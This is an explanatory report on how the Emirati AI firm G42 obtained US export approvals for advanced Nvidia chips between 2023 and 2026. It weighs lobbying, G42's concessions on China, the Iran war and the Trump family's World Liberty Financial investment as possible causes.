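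The deal had two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second could include Nvidia chips that need an export licence, as well as model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agreement also contained a binding security framework developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

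Microsoft said it had developed the deal "in close consultation" with both governments. According to The Circuit's summary, the Commerce Department helped to broker it. Raimondo wanted to bring the UAE out of China's "camp". Her department was therefore promoting a partnership whose second phase would need export licences from one of the department's own bureaus. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended the deal at a public event in June 2024, calling work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development and one that we want to encourage", Lim reported.

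These officials had reasons to favour the deal whether or not anyone lobbied them. The US had spent years urging allies to remove Huawei equipment, and a wealthy partner was now prepared to do so at its own expense. Microsoft's support still mattered, because it meant officials could deal with a large American company instead of one their intelligence agencies distrusted.

Microsoft also discussed G42's case with members of Congress. Representatives Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, who chaired the two House committees that later questioned the deal, wrote that they had held "numerous productive conversations with Microsoft" about reducing the risks from G42. This is the clearest evidence that someone other than the Emiratis was discussing the case with lawmakers, but it does not show who spoke for Microsoft or what they asked for.

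Microsoft has in-house lobbyists and reports their work quarterly under the LDA. If they took part in those conversations, the record would be under Microsoft's name, and a search for G42 as a client would not find it. The published accounts by the Associated Press, Reuters and the two committees do not cite a Microsoft lobbying report. Even a report that named G42 would reveal little about what the effort cost, because companies give a single total for all their lobbying, and an entry on export controls could cover Microsoft's sales in dozens of countries.

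Smith's board seat makes it even harder to separate the two companies' interests. He was Microsoft's president, with an investment in G42 to protect, and also owed duties to G42 as a director, so both companies stood to gain when he spoke to an official about export policy in the Gulf.

Members of Congress were divided. Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had "serious concerns" that Commerce was not protecting American technology. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, praised the deal and called the UAE a strategic ally, according to The Circuit.

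### The July 2024 letter

On 10 July 2024, McCaul and Moolenaar wrote to Sullivan about the second phase. McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Moolenaar had succeeded Gallagher at the House Select Committee. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese military and other parts of the Chinese state. They also asked it to assess the risk that American hardware or research would reach China through the partnership.

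They wanted to see the results before G42 received any technology, services or research, according to the letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024). They also asked for briefings before the administration approved the second phase, which they said would need "significantly more robust" safeguards than the first. The letter had no power to stop the deal and did not ask the administration to cancel it. The two men endorsed Sullivan's efforts to work with companies like Microsoft.

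The letter contains a careless dating error. To show that China was still courting the UAE, McCaul and Moolenaar wrote that the Emirati president had discussed AI cooperation in Beijing "earlier this month", but their footnote cites a report from 30 May. The error does not undermine their point, since the visit came six weeks after the Microsoft announcement.

The next day Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, published a one-page *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024). The summary acknowledges that the deal "could be very positive for America" but warns of a back door to China. It presents Gallagher's January allegations as a finding of the whole committee. Unlike the letter to Sullivan, it also describes G42 as "under the control of" the UAE government.

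### The cancelled meetings

Republican and Democratic staff from the House Select Committee planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials during a trip to the region on 16–19 July. They wanted to discuss the transfer of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The meetings in the UAE never happened. A committee spokesperson, who had been briefed on the cancellations and did not want to be named, told Alper that Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop them, citing the letter to Sullivan.

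The embassy blamed "a miscommunication" and said it had learned of the delegation only shortly before it was due to arrive. In the remarks Alper quoted, it neither confirmed nor denied that Otaiba had stepped in. The two versions are partly compatible, since an ambassador annoyed by the letter could have used the short notice as grounds to refuse. But the committee's version comes from one unnamed person who represented a party to the dispute. The State Department declined to comment.

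If Otaiba did intervene, he probably hurt G42. The company lost a chance to answer its critics in person, and the spokesperson warned that Congress would now take a closer interest in the negotiations. In an almost certainly deliberate contrast, the spokesperson added that Saudi officials had met the same delegation and were "very eager" to address American concerns.

G42 at first referred Alper's questions to the Emirati government. A spokesperson for the company later told Reuters that it was "entirely understandable and appropriate" for the US government to take an interest in how AI develops. Cartier and Abdallah reported that G42 would work with its American partners and the Emirati government to meet "the highest global standards". The remarks they quoted did not explain why the July meetings had fallen through.

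## What Washington decided, and how far lobbying explains it

The committee staff did not get their meetings in Abu Dhabi in July 2024, but G42 began installing new Nvidia chips that year. Two years later it could buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, though only until April 2027.

### The Entity List

BIS seems never to have put G42 on the Entity List. The Senate Banking Democrats, who had good reason to mention a listing, wrote only that G42 had been "under evaluation" for one. In July 2026 BIS named G42 an approved buyer of advanced chips in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). That approval does not override restrictions on particular end users, such as an Entity List entry, so it would have been little use to a listed company.

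G42's absence from the list means less after October 2025, because BIS stopped adding names to it. Malay Mail (2026) reported that by June 2026 BIS had gone longer without a new listing than at any time in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing" the list.

### The approvals of 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration approved the first known sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in 2024. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) reported the approval that September, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. By then, G42 was just starting to deploy the chips, which included a sizeable order of H100s. Semafor dated the approval only to "earlier this year", so it is unclear whether it came before or after McCaul and Moolenaar's July request for an intelligence assessment ahead of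 any transfer.

In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that would have capped chip exports to many countries. Days later, Washington and Abu Dhabi announced a technology partnership under which G42 would lead a consortium to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Middle East Eye reported that the UAE expected to buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 going directly to G42.

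Older rules still required a licence for each sale, and some officials did not want G42 to get one. In July 2025 they were weighing whether to sell to one of Tahnoon's companies at all, according to Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. That October, Commerce issued the first licences under the partnership to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and none to G42.

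On 19 November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's allowance was about a third of what it had hoped to receive each year.

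Delivery was slow. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes a shipment that arrived in May 2026 as the UAE's first of Nvidia's advanced chips. But G42 was already deploying H100s in 2024, so this was probably the first shipment under the November approval.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS then moved the UAE, with effect from 10 July 2026, from Country Group D:4, the category that had brought it under the 2023 chip controls, to A:5, alongside close American allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips in the UAE but exempted Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies and their subsidiaries, and the Emirati companies G42 and Core42. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations.

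G42's exemption is narrower than the others. Unlike the government agencies and the American companies, G42 and Core42 cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that covers some military and other sensitive goods. Their approval also expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April, but the published rule gives 6 April.) If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

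BIS did not define a US company in the rule. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 was also considering setting up a new entity in the United States and had made no final decision, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). G42 declined to discuss the talks. Tahnoon could lose control of the company in a majority sale, which would be a far bigger concession than dropping a supplier.

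A newer rule limits what G42 can do with its chips. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS put this control in the part of the regulations that G42's July approval does not override, so it should apply to G42 as well. Just Security had criticised the July rule for removing limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and the November rule restores at least some of those limits.

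### What the dates rule out

G42 reached its understanding with BIS in 2023. A lobbying firm hired after that cannot have produced the understanding, but it could have helped defend it once Congress started asking why BIS had placed no restrictions on the company. The table applies the same test to other possible causes, where "possible" means only that the cause came before the outcome.

| Decision | G42's concessions on China | Embassy lobbyists' meeting requests about AI, from January 2025 | World Liberty stake, January 2025 | Emirati support in the Iran war, 2026 |
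| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS understanding, 2023 | Part of the bargain | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Nvidia sales, 2024 | Possible | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 35,000-chip approval, November 2025 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Too late |
| Licence-free access, July 2026 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Lobbying and direct contact

The best evidence that paid lobbying played a part is that the UAE embassy's lobbyists at Akin Gump started asking congressional offices for meetings about AI ten months before Commerce approved 35,000 chips for G42. Congress does not issue export licences, but Akin could still have helped by reassuring members who might have tried to block the sales. Its filings do not show that it did. G42 has no disclosed lobbying firm of its own for 2023 or 2024.

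The Senate Banking Democrats point to one policy that the UAE had reportedly long lobbied for, a faster Treasury review of foreign investments. The Treasury announced a pilot version in May 2025. This suggests that Emirati lobbying can get results in Washington, but the pilot did not give G42 any chips.

G42's own leaders had access that few lobbyists could match. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that Tahnoon and company executives travelled to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to press Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials for chips. That article covered G42's exclusion from the October licences, and Commerce approved the company's chips the following month, so the same lobbying preceded both a setback and a success. The contact is well documented, but showing that it changed the decision would require further evidence, such as an official's account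 of being persuaded or a draft licence that was expanded after a meeting.

Tahnoon also approached the White House directly after the Iran war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TNW cites. The July rule followed within months. This timing suggests more strongly that lobbying played a part, but the war had also made the UAE more useful to Washington, so the administration might have issued the rule anyway.

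The Emirati side credits its own diplomacy. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, wrote that the November approval followed "sustained engagement between both governments". G42 attributed the July rule to "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations" and to work on protecting technology. "Engagement" could mean almost anything from talks about security conditions to ordinary lobbying, and both Al Otaiba and G42 had an interest in presenting the decisions as a reward for earning Washington's trust.

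### G42's concessions on China

G42's concessions explain the 2024 approval better than lobbying does. According to Semafor, the company built new data centres using only hardware made in Western countries and stripped Chinese parts out of its old ones, even parts that were unplugged. It barred Chinese nationals from working in them and hired US Defense Department contractors to look for weaknesses in its security. Semafor reported that these efforts helped lead officials to approve the sale. Semafor relied on unnamed sources, but its account fits the dates, and the measures addressed the officials' main fear about China.

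There are doubts about how much G42 really gave up. The Senate Banking Democrats allege that it tried to obscure its ties to China by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. They cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate had taken on G42's China fund. The transfer alone does not prove that G42 was trying to hide anything, though it left the investments with another Abu Dhabi firm.

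The concessions explain what happened in 2025 less well. G42 already had its security measures in place when Commerce left it out of the October licences, and Semafor noted that the company had few upgrades left to offer. Something else must have changed by 19 November. It may have been the UAE's investment in the US, since Commerce reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, according to Just Security.

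G42 made another concession before the July 2026 rule. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing in February that the company had agreed to build a monitoring system for its Emirati data centres. American policymakers could use it to check that nobody was accessing the chips in breach of export rules, TNW reported. But in explaining the rule, BIS cited the UAE's military and commercial partnership with the United States and the country's own export controls, and did not mention anything G42 had done.

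### Drawing the UAE away from China

American officials also wanted the UAE to use American rather than Chinese technology. Supporters of the sales argued that excluding the country would push it towards Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Both administrations acted on this idea. Biden officials backed the Microsoft deal as an alternative to Huawei, and Trump's Commerce Department justified the November 2025 approvals as a way to promote "American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy".

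Other Gulf states benefited from the same policy. Humain got as many chips as G42 on the same day. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) If Washington was willing to supply several Gulf countries, it is harder to argue that G42 needed special influence to get chips.

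This explanation fits almost any decision, even a refusal, since BIS had already used the threat of restrictions to get G42 to turn to American technology. It also doesn't explain why the chips had to go to G42, because the October 2025 licences put American AI in the UAE while American companies kept control of the hardware.

The UAE got better terms than Saudi Arabia in July 2026, a difference that lobbying also does not explain but the Iran war probably does. In its rule, BIS praised the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and the Journal's headline described the chips as a reward for supporting the war. Just Security also thought officials probably wanted to reward a vocal supporter, but found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

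By then David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had dismissed as "bogus" the fear that chips sold to the UAE would end up in China. Sacks argued in March 2026 that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China, The National (2026) reported. This argument is weak, because Iran could have had military reasons to attack a data centre whoever its customers were. But it shows that a senior adviser no longer shared the concern that had held up G42's chips.

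### The World Liberty Financial investment

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with co-founders Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for about $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) summarises its findings.

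Senate Banking Democrats make the fullest case that the investment influenced policy, in a partisan report that draws mainly on press coverage. According to the report, Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's chief executive and general counsel, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. Then, in May 2025, Tahnoon's investment firm MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

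The Democrats list ten later government actions that benefited the UAE and conclude that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. That wording is appropriately cautious, but the list makes some actions look more like favours to the UAE than they were. It includes the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule had also restricted many other countries, and G42 still needed licences after it ended. The list also includes the approval of 35,000 chips for G42, but the report does not mention that Humain got the same number.

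The delays also weaken the case that money simply bought influence. Six months after the investment, officials were still resisting direct sales to G42. The company waited ten months for its first approval under Trump, and then got far fewer chips than it wanted.

The July 2026 rule is harder to dismiss, because it gave the UAE much more than its neighbours. BIS also wrote that it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, without giving a separate reason. According to the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent a letter that August citing a Politico report that staff had warned of major security risks and the White House had gone ahead anyway. The committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) had already linked the rule to the World Liberty deal, from which Warren said Trump had made $263 million.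 If Politico is right, someone senior overruled the staff, but the reason could equally have been World Liberty or the war.

The White House and World Liberty deny any connection. "There are no conflicts of interest," said Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, who pointed out that Trump's children manage a trust holding his assets. David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty, said that Trump and Steve Witkoff "had no involvement in the deal" and that it gave investors no influence over policy. The New American, a conservative magazine, quoted both responses to the Journal. The trust does not rule out a conflict, since Trump's family still profits from the company. Helberg instead argued at the February hearing that the accusation wrongly assumed the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the chips. The approval for Humain supports his argument about the 2025 decision, but not about the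 better terms that the UAE received in 2026.

Members of Congress have tried to find out whether anyone from World Liberty discussed export controls with the officials in charge of them. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked Under Secretary Kessler, who runs BIS. According to her office, Kessler testified that he had not taken part in any such conversations with the company or Trump's family, but did not say whether Lutnick had. She and Representative Gregory Meeks then wrote to Lutnick to ask him. Lutnick's answer matters more than Kessler's because he had met Tahnoon about the chips and because, under the July rule, the Commerce Secretary will decide any application by G42 to keep its access.
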